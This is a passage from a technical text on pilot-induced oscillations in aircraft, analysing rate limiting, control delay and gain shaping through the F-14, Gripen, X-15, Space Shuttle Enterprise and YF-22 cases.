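A pilot already moving the stick as far as the breakpoint would reach the stability limit by moving it only a third further. This estimate is somewhat low because it uses only the gain at the peak of each swing, and the stick also passes through the middle range, where the gain is lower. Averaging over the whole swing in the usual way (by taking the part of the output at the frequency of the input) puts the limit at about 1.6 times the breakpoint. If the slope ratio is below 1.5, the gain can never rise enough to use up the margin, however far the stick moves.

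Gain shaping and rate limiting can reinforce each other. The steeper outer slope turns a moderate stick movement into a large surface command, so the surface reaches its top speed sooner. The loop may then have more gain and more lag than it had a second earlier.

### Two failures without warning

A test of the F-14, a US Navy fighter, shows how this can defeat careful testing. The test team was evaluating a backup control system that cut the top speed of the horizontal tail from 35 to 10 degrees per second. For a swing at 4 radians per second, rate limiting then starts at a command of 2.5 degrees instead of almost 9. The team knew this might cause an oscillation during aerial refuelling, so it moved towards the tanker in stages and checked the handling at each one. According to the test report quoted in *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience*, the handling was still good about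 5 feet from the basket, the funnel at the end of the tanker's hose.

The F-14 began to oscillate in pitch as soon as its probe touched the tanker's basket. The pilot immediately cut the engines to idle and extended the speedbrakes, but by the time the probe came free, the F-14 had risen above the tanker's tail fin and rolled to a 90-degree bank. A chase aircraft 500 feet to the side had to manoeuvre sharply to avoid a collision.

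Recordings from a later flight, on which a similar event occurred, show why the gradual approach had revealed nothing. The pilot's pitch inputs tripled in the last seconds before contact. Until the final 2 or 3 feet, the pilot had been holding position relative to the tanker's fuselage, where an error of a few feet was acceptable. The pilot then began to aim at the basket, which required accuracy to within inches. If the surface commands also tripled at the same frequency, the increase would have taken any command above 62 percent of onset directly past the fully developed condition. The stages had changed the distance to the tanker, but the pilot's task, and so the gain, had stayed much the same until the end.

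In the second crash of the JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, rate limiting also disabled the automatic system that kept the aircraft stable. The pilot was flying a public display in Stockholm in 1993 and rolled sharply to level the wings before accelerating past the crowd. The roll command drove the control surfaces to the limit of their travel and, shortly afterwards, of their speed. The aircraft rolled further than expected, so the pilot reversed the stick, again demanding more travel and speed than the surfaces could provide.

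The surfaces were already moving as fast as they could, so they could not carry out the automatic corrections either. A later analysis found that the effective delay between the stick and the aircraft's pitch acceleration had risen from less than 0.1 seconds to about 0.8 seconds. With another 0.2 seconds for the pilot's own delay, the crossover model's limit falls from more than 5 radians per second to about 1.6. No pilot could be expected to adapt to that change in the time available. The aircraft pitched up steeply, and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds. Nobody in the crowd was hurt. The event began as an oscillation in roll and ended as a single departure in pitch, so the crossover calculation indicates how much control the pilot had lost but does not reproduce the crash.

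### Whether rate limiting starts the oscillation

Almost every recorded severe oscillation includes extensive rate limiting, but engineers disagree about its role. One explanation is that excessive delay starts the oscillation, which grows until the control surfaces reach their top speed. Rate limiting then makes the oscillation worse, but an aircraft with less delay would never have reached that limit. The other explanation is that rate limiting can come first and destabilise an aircraft that had no serious fault.

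We cannot tell from most flight records which of these explanations is right, because both predict that the control surfaces will be rate limited once the oscillation is large. The National Research Council's committee found that few recordings captured the moments before this in enough detail. It thought engineers had paid too little attention to rate limiting as a trigger, but also said the process was poorly understood.

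Better evidence comes from aircraft that passed the usual tests for excessive delay but still oscillated. On the X-15's first free flight, on 8 June 1959, the aircraft began a severe pitching oscillation as Scott Crossfield was landing it. In the flight record, the tail surface moves in a triangular wave. Klyde and colleagues found that when they left out rate limiting, the aircraft passed all their tests for a tendency to oscillate and reached the top level on most measures of general handling. Without rate limiting, they calculated an oscillation frequency of 5.31 radians per second, about 60 percent above the observed 3.3. When they included the surface's limit of 15 degrees per second, they got 2.73, within 20 percent of the observed value.

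Klyde and Mitchell repeated the X-15 calculation for commands of different sizes. A 3-degree command did not reach the rate limit, and a 6-degree command had little effect. Commands of 9 degrees or more moved the aircraft into the range that engineers associate with oscillation. This is good evidence that the X-15 became dangerous only with rate limiting, but it does not explain why the pilot's commands were so large.

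The YF-12, a high-speed interceptor, passed the same kinds of test but still oscillated severely during refuelling. The limits were inside its automatic stabiliser, so reaching them changed how the aircraft behaved as well as delaying its response. The first explanation fits other cases better. An experimental F-8 with digital fly-by-wire already had poor dynamics before it oscillated, so rate limiting may not have started the oscillation.

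In a 1997 flight experiment, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School isolated the effect of the rate limit by changing it and keeping the rest of the aircraft the same. They used an NT-33A, an aircraft whose computers can make it fly like other aircraft. Three pilots followed a moving target on a display under seven limits on the speed of the elevator, the surface that controls pitch, from 157 down to 10 degrees per second. Klyde and Mitchell describe the results for three simulated aircraft.

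| Simulated aircraft | Source of its handling | Effect of lowering the rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2D | A naturally stable, responsive airframe | No oscillation reported, even at 10 degrees/s |
| 2P | The same airframe with an added filter on the pilot's command | A growing tendency to oscillate |
| 2DU | A very unstable airframe, stabilised by computer to respond like 2D | At least one growing oscillation at every lowered limit |

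2D and 2DU responded to the pilot in the same way until the elevator reached its rate limit. For 2D, a limit of 30 degrees per second slightly improved the ratings because it softened a somewhat abrupt response. For 2DU, the limit interrupted the rapid elevator movements that kept the airframe stable. In one run at 20 degrees per second, a small oscillation began after about 3 seconds and started to grow after 10, and the safety pilot took over at 15. In a comparable run with no added limit, the elevator moved more slowly than 20 degrees per second over 90 percent of the time, but the aircraft still depended on the occasional faster movements.

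The experiment shows that rate limiting can start a severe oscillation, since lowering the limit was enough to make 2DU uncontrollable, but also that rate limiting is not sufficient by itself. The evidence is limited to three pilots and one kind of task. Mitchell, Kish and Seo (1998), in *A flight investigation of pilot-induced oscillation due to rate limiting*, reached the same conclusions, but from the same flights, so their paper is not independent confirmation. They described the result for the resistant aircraft more cautiously, saying that severe rate limiting did not consistently make it oscillate.

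The reverse sequence, in which delay causes an oscillation that drives the surfaces to their limits, is very likely in an aircraft that is already susceptible. Klyde and Mitchell treat this as apparent but did not examine it. Each explanation therefore fits some aircraft. Reducing delay should prevent the oscillations that delay starts, but it would not have helped 2DU, which handled acceptably until the elevator reached its limit.

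Even in such an aircraft, the failure depends on how the pilot flies. Seven pilots later flew 2DU in a ground simulator with the limit set at 20 degrees per second. Six had growing oscillations and gave it the worst handling rating. The seventh flew it twice without reaching the limit, because that pilot controlled it less tightly than the others. Klyde and Mitchell point out that if this pilot had been a manufacturer's chief test pilot, the company might have built the aircraft.

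## Reconstructing the Enterprise landing of 1977

Rockwell International built the Enterprise, a full-size Space Shuttle prototype without working engines, so that NASA could test whether pilots could land the Shuttle as a glider. In 1977 a modified Boeing 747 carried it aloft for five gliding flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. On the fifth flight it oscillated in pitch, touched down, and then oscillated in roll. The Enterprise had both faults discussed in the previous section: a long delay in the control system and control surfaces that reached their top speed. Engineers later studied the two faults separately, so this landing is a good case for working out which mattered more.

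### Four lakebed landings and one on a runway

The Enterprise made its first four landings, between 12 August and 12 October, on a 44-square-mile dry lakebed, where the exact touchdown point hardly mattered. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Orbiter Approach and Landing Test Final Evaluation Report* (1978), it landed about a mile past the predicted point on the first flight and 680 feet past it on the second. *Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation* (Smith, 1981) reports that all four landings passed without incident and that pitch control received a rating of about 2 on the Cooper-Harper scale, well within the satisfactory range.

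On 26 October, commander Fred Haise and pilot Gordon Fullerton had to land at a particular spot on a 15,000-foot concrete runway. NASA wanted data on how the tyres behaved on a paved surface, though this did not in itself require a precise touchdown.

Merlin, Bendrick and Holland describe the descent in *Breaking the Mishap Chain* (2012). At 4,000 feet the crew noticed that they had drifted above the planned path, so Haise lowered the nose and opened the speed brakes. The Enterprise reached the runway at the right height but 20 knots too fast, and floated about 4 feet above the concrete. Haise pushed the hand controller forward to bring it down, with no apparent effect. The Enterprise rose slightly, then touched down smoothly at 180 knots, about 1,000 feet past the mark, which is little more than three seconds of flight at that speed.

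The Enterprise then skipped back into the air and rolled to the right. When Haise tried to level the wings, the Enterprise began to rock from side to side. The crew realised that the roll commands were abnormally large and that the response was lagging behind them. Haise stopped commanding roll, and the rocking died away. The Enterprise landed again about six seconds after the first touchdown and came safely to a stop.

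### The pitch oscillation nobody noticed

The flight data show that the trouble began about 8 seconds before the first touchdown. Smith describes pitch inputs at about 0.5 hertz, with the controller moving more than 20 degrees from one extreme to the other. The elevons, the wing surfaces that control pitch and roll, swung through an average of about 15 degrees and reached the software's rate limit of 20 degrees per second. The pitch rate varied over a range of 7 degrees per second, and the oscillation neither grew nor died away. Including the roll oscillation, the event lasted more than 12 seconds.

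Neither crew member noticed the pitch oscillation. At that pitch rate and frequency, the nose moves only about one degree up and down, and the view from the cockpit was too limited for such small changes to be obvious. The cockpit was also close to the point about which the Shuttle rotates, so the crew could not feel the motion well. Merlin and colleagues report that Haise was aware only of landing long. Klyde's definition of a pilot-induced oscillation requires swings large enough for the pilot to notice, so this one would hardly qualify, although engineers have always treated it as one.

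The same geometry made it hard to control height. The elevon movement that raises the nose also reduces lift, so the Shuttle sinks at first. About half a second passes before the pilot can detect any motion. Haise was trying to control the rate of descent, and each correction appeared at first to have done nothing.

The published figures conflict on whether the elevons reached their maximum speed. At half a hertz, a swing from one extreme to the other lasts one second, so elevons moving constantly at a limit of 20 degrees per second would cover 20 degrees. They covered about 15, but a smooth swing of that size would need a peak speed of nearly 24 degrees per second, so they were probably at their limit for part of each swing but not all of it. Merlin and colleagues give 12 degrees of travel at 0.6 hertz and a limit of 26 degrees per second. A smooth swing with those figures would stay just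 below the limit, yet Merlin and colleagues also say the elevons were at the limit for most of the touchdown sequence.

### How pitch commands blocked roll control

Rate limiting clearly mattered in roll. The hydraulic supply restricted how fast the elevons could move, and the software gave pitch commands priority, so roll commands were delayed when pitch used up the available speed. Riley and Miller (1980), in *Simulator Study of the Effect of Control-System Time Delays*, put this delay at nearly 0.8 seconds. In a half-hertz oscillation, that is about 144 degrees of lag, not counting the delays of the pilot and the rest of the aircraft.

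Accounts differ on what tipped the Enterprise to the right. Riley and Miller say that one wheel touched first. Merlin and colleagues say that the wings were level at touchdown, and suggest that Haise may have accidentally commanded some roll while pushing the controller forward, because it was mounted at an angle to the vehicle's axis. Either would have been enough to start the roll oscillation, given how delayed the roll response was. When Haise released the controller, both oscillations stopped.

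### Separating gain, delay and rate limiting

Smith wanted to know how much each factor contributed to the pitch oscillation. He represented the pilot as a gain with no delay, like the synchronous pilot described earlier, and calculated how each part of the control system changed the size and timing of a regular stick movement. He then found the pilot gain that would just sustain an oscillation at the frequency where the total lag reached 180 degrees. He repeated this for stick movements of up to 15 degrees and for added delays of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 seconds.

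The size of the stick movement mattered because the Enterprise had gain shaping. The table applies Smith's shaping formula, including the small dead zone around the centre. The last column gives his result with 0.1 seconds of delay.

| Stick movement from centre (degrees) | Command after shaping (degrees) | Command per degree of stick | Frequency at which rate limiting takes hold (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
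| 5 | 2.1 | 0.42 | None up to 8 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 0.70 | About 3.5 |
| 15 | 14.3 | 0.95 | About 2 |

Doubling the controller movement from 5 to 10 degrees more than triples the command. A pilot making large movements therefore needs less gain to sustain an oscillation, which Smith attributes mainly to the shaping rather than to rate limiting. Haise was moving the controller about 10 degrees each way at 3 to 3.5 radians per second, close to the point where rate limiting begins.

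Smith calculated that, beyond that point, rate limiting adds about 50 degrees of lag to the pitch-rate response, and that the lag in pitch attitude grows by about 70 degrees at the largest inputs. Rate limiting also reduces the loop's gain.

Even for small movements, adding 0.1 seconds of delay at least halved the pilot gain needed to sustain an oscillation. In the crossover model, raising the total delay from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds lowers the gain limit by only a quarter. Part of the difference is that Smith's simulated pilot has no delay, so an extra tenth of a second is a larger share of the total. Smith also put the delay inside the automatic feedback loop, where it delays the computer's corrections as well as the pilot's. He found that with 0.4 seconds of delay, the control system itself became highly susceptible to oscillation at about 3 radians per second.

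Smith's model oscillates at about 3.5 radians per second whether the stick moves 5 or 10 degrees, close to the frequency in the flight record. But the 5-degree case involves no rate limiting, so the match cannot show that rate limiting caused the oscillation. For the X-15, by contrast, Klyde and colleagues calculated a frequency close to the observed one only when they included the rate limit.

### How much delay the loop could tolerate

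Smith cites an Air Force estimate that the control system may have contained up to 0.38 seconds of equivalent delay. Teper, DiMarco and colleagues (1981), in *Analyses of Shuttle Orbiter Approach and Landing Conditions*, estimated 0.264 seconds by fitting a simple model to the vehicle's pitch response. An equivalent delay depends on the model used to define it, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

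Teper and colleagues compared the Enterprise with the YF-12, which had flown the same kind of approach without trouble, although it had oscillated while refuelling. The main difference in pitch response was the delay, which was only 0.093 seconds in the YF-12. They used a standard pilot model that included a reaction delay and some anticipation. The modelled pilot could control pitch at frequencies up to just under 3.5 radians per second in the Enterprise before the loop became unstable, and up to about 5.5 in the YF-12.

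The crossover model's formula, ωc = π/(2τ), converts these limits into total delays of 0.45 and 0.29 seconds. Subtracting each aircraft's own delay leaves about 0.19 seconds for the pilot in both cases, close to the 0.18 seconds measured in the laboratory for people controlling a vehicle's rate. This agreement is more a check on the arithmetic than new evidence, since the pilot model came from the same body of research. The pilot's delay can still be used to predict how much delay the Enterprise could tolerate. At the 3.4 radians per second that Teper and colleagues read from the flight record, pilot and vehicle together can have at most 0.46 seconds of delay, which leaves about 0.27 for the vehicle. The Enterprise's delay was 0.264 seconds, just under that limit.

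If the vehicle's delay had been 0.38 seconds, the same pilot would have reached the limit at about 2.8 radians per second, noticeably slower than the recorded oscillation. The lower estimate of the delay fits the flight better, at least in this simple model.

The pilot was also controlling height, which made matters worse. Teper and colleagues found a slower oscillation of 1.9 radians per second in the altitude record, and their model approximately reproduced both frequencies. The model represents a pilot who corrects height by changing pitch, so it has two gains, one for pitch and one for height. Near the condition that matched the flight, the pilot could change the height gain by only about 15 percent in total before one of the oscillations began to grow. Reducing either gain alone could worsen the instability, and the pilot could restore stability only by reducing both together.

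### The simulator study of added delay

Riley and Miller tested the effect of delay directly in a moving-base simulator at NASA's Langley Research Center. Their subjects were two astronauts, two research pilots and a simulation engineer. One of the astronauts had flown the Enterprise in the landing tests. The simulated Shuttle had almost no control-system delay and no rate limiting. Riley and Miller added equal delays to pitch and roll just after the hand controller.

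Instead of landing, the subjects followed a target aircraft for 60 seconds, keeping a pair of crosshairs on its tailpipe as it changed height and the distance shrank from 600 feet to 300. Riley and Miller shortened the distance to make the subjects control their aircraft more and more tightly, as pilots do just before touchdown. Each subject flew six runs at each delay. Three also flew with a 0.625-second delay, and three repeated the task while using a thumbwheel to keep an unstable audio tone steady.

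The table shows the results without the audio task alongside the crossover model's limit. The total delay includes 0.047 seconds for the simulator's computing and 0.19 seconds for the pilot.

| Added delay (s) | Total delay (s) | Calculated limit (rad/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 6.6 | No oscillations; pilots' overall rating 3 |
| 0.125 | 0.36 | 4.3 | No oscillations, though subjects could detect the delay |
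| 0.25 | 0.49 | 3.2 | Oscillations began; ratings 4½ to 6 |
| 0.375 | 0.61 | 2.6 | Oscillations generally more frequent |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 2.1 | Oscillations generally more frequent |

The predicted tolerance of 0.46 seconds falls between the delay that caused no trouble and the one at which oscillations began. Riley and Miller estimated that the Enterprise's delay was about 0.25 seconds, the same delay at which the oscillations appeared. The agreement is encouraging but loose. The delays were tested in steps of 0.125 seconds, so any prediction between 0.36 and 0.49 seconds would have passed, and the calculation assumes that pilots cancel the vehicle's other lags by anticipating them. *Comparison of analytical predictions of longitudinal short period pilot-induced oscillations* treats the tracking task more fully. It calculates the oscillation frequency and the tolerable total delay of pilot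 and control system, and accounts for the distance to the target, which the crossover formula leaves out.

Tracking accuracy followed a similar pattern, worsening at a delay of 0.25 seconds for the four pilots but not until 0.375 seconds for the engineer, who made short, separate inputs instead of continuous ones. The theory would predict this, because a person who waits between corrections has a lower effective gain, but the evidence comes from only one subject. The audio task worsened the ratings by one or two points and tended to bring on oscillations more often or at shorter delays.

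The task differed from a landing in ways that limit the comparison. All the subjects found sideways tracking harder than vertical tracking, whereas the Enterprise's trouble started in pitch. The hand controller was also different, and the pilots thought its resistance in roll was too light for the task. One astronaut said the task revealed a tendency to oscillate but was hard to relate directly to the landing.

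### Whether rate limiting caused the pitch oscillation

Riley and Miller had removed the rate limits, so their results show that delay alone can make such a vehicle oscillate. Teper and colleagues also left rate limiting out of their model and still came close to both frequencies in the flight record. They concluded that rate limiting contributed little, if anything, to the pitch oscillation. They also calculated that the pilot would have considerably more room for error if the Shuttle had the YF-12's pitch response but kept its own awkward response in height.

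Nguyen, Lowenberg and Neild (2021), in *Effect of Actuator Saturation on Pilot-Induced Oscillation*, give rate limiting a larger role. They applied a regular stick movement to a version of Smith's model with 0.4 seconds of delay, and found that the same movement could produce two steady responses. With a 15-degree movement at 1.55 radians per second, the vehicle could lag the stick by either 22 degrees or 177 degrees, and a disturbance could switch it from the smaller lag to the larger. It returned to the smaller lag only when the stick movement was reduced to 3.9 degrees. With 0.1 seconds of delay the jump was smaller, and it disappeared only when they cut the delay further.

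This clearly demonstrates a flying-qualities cliff in a model of the Shuttle, but it is weaker as an explanation of the landing. The jump is demonstrated at 1.55 and 1.96 radians per second, well below the recorded 3 to 3.5. The analysis also leaves out the stick shaping and applies the stick movement from outside, with no pilot responding to the vehicle.

Delay was therefore probably the main cause of the pitch oscillation, though rate limiting may have made it worse. Rate limiting and the priority given to pitch then turned a small, unnoticed oscillation into an obvious one in roll. Merlin and colleagues place the whole event in Category II, the class for rate limiting, but that category fits the roll oscillation better than the pitch oscillation.

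### Why the warnings did not prevent it

Smith writes that earlier investigations, including an analysis of the Shuttle's aerodynamics and some simulator studies, had predicted the problem. The report he cites for the analysis is dated August 1979, almost two years after the flight. Its author may have reached the conclusion earlier, but the citation does not show that NASA was warned before the flight.

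The simulator studies are better candidates, since engineers ran them during the landing tests and they did show a tendency to oscillate. Data from the fourth flight, two weeks before the fifth, also contained a warning. Teper and colleagues found a milder pitch oscillation just before touchdown, although the landing had seemed normal.

A simulator warning would also have been easy to doubt. Powers (1984) reports in *Space Shuttle Pilot-Induced-Oscillation Research Testing* that even in 1978, when engineers knew what to look for, pilots on an advanced moving-base simulator made normal landings with little sign of the problem. The problem became clear only when they followed another aircraft closely. Powers thought no simulation produces the same sense of urgency as flight. Anyone weighing such results in October 1977 would also have had four successful landings and a rating of 2 from the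 real vehicle to consider.

That rating was probably accurate for the task the pilots had been flying. On the lakebed they did not have to hit a mark, and a pilot who can land a mile long has little reason to make large, rapid corrections. With movements of 5 degrees or less, the Enterprise had a low gain and no rate limiting. The runway landing required quicker and larger corrections, so it tested behaviour that the earlier ratings had hardly covered. When eight NASA pilots later flew 155 approaches in an aircraft that imitated the Shuttle, only 15 percent earned a satisfactory rating, according to Merlin and colleagues.

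Expectations of accuracy may have added to the pressure on Haise. Two years earlier, John Manke had landed the X-24B, another unpowered research craft, exactly on a target line on the same runway, and had said that pilots could expect to touch down within 500 feet of their aim. Merlin and colleagues suggest that this may have influenced how hard Haise worked the controller, consciously or not. They cannot show that it did, but aiming for a fixed point certainly made the task harder. NASA added a filter to weaken rapid stick inputs and changed the landing technique so that pilots aimed for a touchdown speed instead of a fixed point on the runway.

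## Reconstructing the YF-22 crash

The YF-22, a prototype of the US Air Force's F-22 fighter, crashed at Edwards Air Force Base on 25 April 1992 while sending extensive flight data to the ground. Unlike the Enterprise, which oscillated when its pilot's task became harder, the YF-22 oscillated after the aircraft itself changed in the middle of a stick movement. It had thrust vectoring, so its engine nozzles could tilt the exhaust up or down to help pitch the aircraft. *Report Pinpoints Factors Leading to YF-22 Crash* (Dornheim, 1992) summarises the Air Force's investigation in detail.

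### From go-around to impact

Lockheed test pilot Thomas Morgenfeld was making low passes over the runway for a photo session. He ended each pass with a go-around, adding power and climbing away instead of landing. The first went smoothly. On the second, two minutes later, he also lit the afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust for more thrust. Thrust vectoring was on during both go-arounds.

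At 175 knots and about 40 feet, Morgenfeld raised the landing gear handle while holding the stick fully forward. He released the stick 0.2 seconds later, and the nose rose unexpectedly. He pushed the stick fully forward again for 0.3 seconds, and the aircraft began to swing up and down as he moved the stick between its limits. The oscillation started about one second after he raised the gear handle, and the aircraft hit the runway 7.5 seconds after that.

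*Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* reports four or five oscillations, in which the nose rose at up to 17 degrees per second and fell at up to 26. The YF-22 landed on its belly at about 205 knots, slid 8,000 feet and caught fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Prototype F-22 Fighter Burns After Emergency Landing* reported that Morgenfeld escaped with minor injuries and that the aircraft burned for about an hour and a half. The Air Force decided not to repair it, and Aviation Week (1992) reported that the crash ended the prototype's flight tests.

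### How raising the gear changed the aircraft

The investigators found no malfunction. At these speeds the YF-22's stick mainly commanded a pitch rate, so holding it off-centre made the nose keep rising or falling. The flight control system had three settings for how much pitch rate a given stick movement commanded. The least sensitive applied with the gear down, when the system automatically switched vectoring off. A more sensitive setting applied with the gear up and vectoring off, and the most sensitive with the gear up and vectoring on. Because Morgenfeld had selected vectoring, raising the gear took the aircraft straight from the least sensitive setting to the most sensitive.

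| Stick position | Pitch rate commanded, gear down (degrees/s) | Pitch rate commanded, gear up and vectoring on (degrees/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully forward (0.26 inches) | −2.6 | −10.5 | 4.0 |
| Fully back (0.52 inches) | +5.25 | +17.1 | 3.3 |

According to *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience*, the designers had set the strong nose-down command for high altitude, where a pilot recovering from a stall needs to lower the nose quickly. They had not designed or analysed it for low, slow flight. The investigators blamed this setting rather than the nozzles, and concluded that the aircraft would have been prone to oscillate even with the nozzles disconnected.

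The fourfold change applies only to full forward stick. After allowing for other factors, the investigators estimated that the aircraft became 23 to 155 percent more sensitive, depending on the pitch rate commanded. For some stick movements, raising the gear could therefore have used up the typical 50 percent gain margin.

The flight control system also had a feature meant to prevent a jolt when the settings changed. It calculated how far the change would move the control surfaces and added an equal and opposite bias, which faded over four seconds. With the stick fully forward, the new setting called for 7.9 degrees per second more nose-down pitch than the old one, so the system added a nose-up bias of about 8 degrees per second.

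The bias cancelled the change only while the stick stayed forward. When Morgenfeld released the stick, the nose-down command disappeared, but a nose-up bias of 6 to 7 degrees per second remained, more than full back stick would have commanded with the gear down. The aircraft's trim was also slightly nose-up. Morgenfeld responded with full forward stick, which now commanded four times the pitch rate it had a moment earlier.

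The bias probably started the oscillation but did not sustain it. The published figures fit a bias that decays exponentially with a time constant of about one second. If it decayed this way, less than 3 degrees per second remained after one second and about 1 degree per second after two, while the oscillation continued for several more seconds.

### The lag in the early oscillation

The investigators measured how far each part of the loop lagged behind the part before it. Each cycle of the early oscillation lasted 1.1 seconds.

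| Part of the loop | Lag (s) | Lag (degrees) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: from pitch rate to stick | 0.15 | 49 | 27% |
| Control system: from stick to horizontal tail | 0.05 | 16 | 9% |
| Aircraft: from horizontal tail to pitch rate | 0.35 | 115 | 64% |
| Total | 0.55 | 180 | 100% |

The lags around the loop total half a cycle, as they must in any steady oscillation that the pilot's corrections sustain, whatever the aircraft is like. The total is therefore weak evidence for the investigators' conclusion that the aircraft was extremely susceptible to oscillation. How the lag divides between pilot and aircraft is more informative.

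Morgenfeld's delay of 0.15 seconds made up only about a quarter of the lag. It is close to the shortest delays that McRuer and Krendel reported for people controlling a vehicle's rate in a laboratory, so there is no sign that he reacted slowly. The aircraft and its control system caused the rest. About 0.275 seconds of that was unavoidable, because the tail produces a pitch acceleration, and the pitch rate that builds up from it lags by a quarter of a cycle.

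Even the estimate that the pilot contributed a quarter of the lag assumes he was responding to pitch rate. In a steady swing, the nose reaches its highest point a quarter of a cycle after it is rising fastest. If Morgenfeld was responding to the position of the nose instead, his stick movements came about 0.125 seconds ahead of it, so he was anticipating the motion and the aircraft supplied more than the full 180 degrees of lag. On either assumption, a pilot with faster reactions would still have been flying an aircraft that supplied most of the lag needed for an oscillation.

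### What rate limiting added

From the moment the gear handle went up, the horizontal tail was moving at its software limit of 60 degrees per second, and the nozzles followed it with a lag of up to 0.2 seconds. *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* gives the tail's largest movement as about 20 degrees each way and the oscillation frequency as 0.67 hertz, or 1.5 seconds per cycle. A full cycle of that size is about 80 degrees of travel, which takes 1.33 seconds at the limit, so the tail would be at its limit for about nine-tenths of the cycle.

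According to the investigators, rate limiting added about 0.3 seconds of lag. The oscillation slowed, as expected when lag increases, and they measured a later cycle at 1.85 seconds. In that cycle, 0.3 seconds is 58 degrees of phase lag. The rate-limiting formula given earlier produces the same lag when the peak commanded speed is three times the surface's maximum.

The crossover model predicts a period of four times the delay, not counting the quarter-cycle for accumulation. Without that quarter-cycle, the early delays total 0.275 seconds. Adding 0.3 seconds brings the delay to 0.575 seconds and the predicted period to 2.3 seconds, which is longer than the measured 1.85. Leaving out the pilot's 0.15 seconds gives a period of 1.7 seconds, which is closer. This would fit a pilot who had begun to move in time with the swing instead of reacting to it, but the figures are too rough to establish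 that.

The investigators also measured a delay of 1.2 seconds, or 234 degrees of the later cycle, between the pilot's input and the aircraft's load factor (g-force). This figure cannot be compared directly with the earlier 0.55 seconds, because it covers a different response and leaves out the pilot's own lag. The investigators concluded from this delay and the full stick movements that Morgenfeld could not have recovered while still trying to control the aircraft.

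### Why the pilot thought something had broken

Morgenfeld first noticed what he called "a little bit of a bob". Then the nose dropped hard, and he saw a lot of runway in front of him. The aircraft had never behaved like this before, so he thought something had broken. He looked for warning lights but saw none, because nothing had failed.

He then tried to undo the only change he knew of since the first pass by switching off the afterburner. This was a sensible test, but the afterburner increased the aircraft's pitching power by only 14 percent, and the investigators ruled it out as a factor. The important difference was the stick, which had been fully forward when he raised the gear, and he had no way of knowing from the cockpit that this mattered. He considered continuing the go-around, but after two more plunges he just tried to keep the nose up for the impact.

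When Morgenfeld saw the data several days later, he was surprised by how much forward stick he had used. Full forward stick took 16 pounds of force, but the stick moved only about a quarter of an inch. David Moorhouse, who led the investigation's engineering evaluation, noted that pilots tend to use sidesticks in full, pulsed movements. He also said that a pilot is unaware of being in a pilot-induced oscillation "almost by definition".

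That goes too far, since the crew of the Enterprise recognised their roll oscillation in time to stop it. But Morgenfeld's experience was common. AGARD's *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1995), the record of a meeting organised by NATO's aerospace research group, says that pilots typically know there is a control problem but don't recognise an oscillation. Morgenfeld said he felt "disconnected from the stick", and the rate-limited tail could indeed no longer follow his commands.

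An airline captain made a similar mistake in 1995. An Airbus A320 approaching Washington rolled from side to side for 30 seconds, and the captain reported an uncommanded roll of 30 degrees. According to *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience*, the flight recorder showed that the roll reached a maximum of about 15 degrees, the control surfaces were working normally, and the captain had made 12 large, rapid stick movements.

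In the first public explanation of the YF-22 crash, the Los Angeles Times quoted the Air Force as saying that the aircraft had experienced "uncommanded oscillations". This matched what the pilot had felt, but the flight data later showed that the pilot's commands were helping to drive the oscillations. A pilot's report is good evidence of how an event felt, but it cannot settle whether the pilot's commands contributed to it.

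### The dispute over Ralph Smith's criterion

The investigators judged how susceptible the YF-22 had been using a criterion developed by Ralph Smith, a consultant (not the Smith who analysed the Enterprise landing). In *A Theory for Longitudinal Short-Period Pilot Induced Oscillations*, Ralph Smith (1977) proposed that a pilot's control of pitch attitude can couple with the aircraft's vertical acceleration. He assumed that a pilot in a growing oscillation switches from controlling the pitch attitude he sees to controlling the acceleration he feels. This assumption, which Moorhouse called controversial, is why the investigators measured the delay to load factor as well as to pitch rate.

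The National Research Council describes a version of the criterion for oscillations in which pitch attitude dominates. It estimates a crossover frequency, which reflects how tightly a pilot will control the aircraft, from how steeply the aircraft's response weakens as the stick moves faster. The criterion predicts an oscillation if the aircraft's own lag at that frequency is 180 degrees or more. For an idealised aircraft that responds to the stick with a steady pitch rate after a delay, the estimated frequency is 4.56 radians per second, and the aircraft fails if the delay is more than about 0.34 seconds.

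The main objection to the criterion is that too many aircraft fail it. It predicted that 48 of 51 test cases would be susceptible, but only 17 oscillated. The National Research Council's committee thought the estimated crossover frequency was too high, partly because it came from experiments with exceptionally good subjects and a stick that added no lag. The criterion correctly flags the Enterprise, but it also misses real problems in the X-15, the T-38 and the YF-12 because it does not represent rate limiting or sudden changes in the aircraft's response.

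Ralph Smith answered the charge of false alarms by telling the AGARD workshop that test pilots learn to stay out of the control loop as far as possible, so an aircraft may seem safe in their hands and still oscillate with a service pilot. Moorhouse's experience gives this some support. He had told the workshop that demanding flight tests of a modified F-15 had not revealed the problems the criterion indicated, but when he reviewed all the data after the meeting, he found the undesirable characteristics that Smith had reported. However, this one aircraft cannot account for at least 31 false alarms.

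The criterion needs a measurement of the aircraft's response at each frequency, which assumes that the response is proportional to the input. *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* reports that the YF-22 accident data did not meet this condition well enough because the surfaces were at their rate limits. The investigators also analysed four earlier go-arounds with vectoring on and predicted a moderate oscillation if the pilot tracked pitch closely. The criterion often raises false alarms, so that prediction alone would not have been a strong reason to stop the flights.

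The explanation of the crash does not depend on the criterion, because the change in stick sensitivity comes from the control laws and the flight record shows the rate limiting directly. The dispute is mainly about whether engineers could have predicted the problem. Moorhouse said they could predict that an aircraft was susceptible but not when it would oscillate, and that designers typically did not check for susceptibility.

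### Whether a simulator reproduced the oscillation

*Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* says that piloted simulators could not recreate the event, but Dornheim, quoting the Air Force's report, describes a large oscillation in a fixed-base simulator, which does not move. With vectoring on, pilots tried to bring the nose quickly from 14 degrees to 10 degrees. Whenever they did this aggressively, the simulated aircraft went into a large oscillation that did not die away, with a period of 1.4 seconds. They captured the new attitude easily when they were less aggressive.

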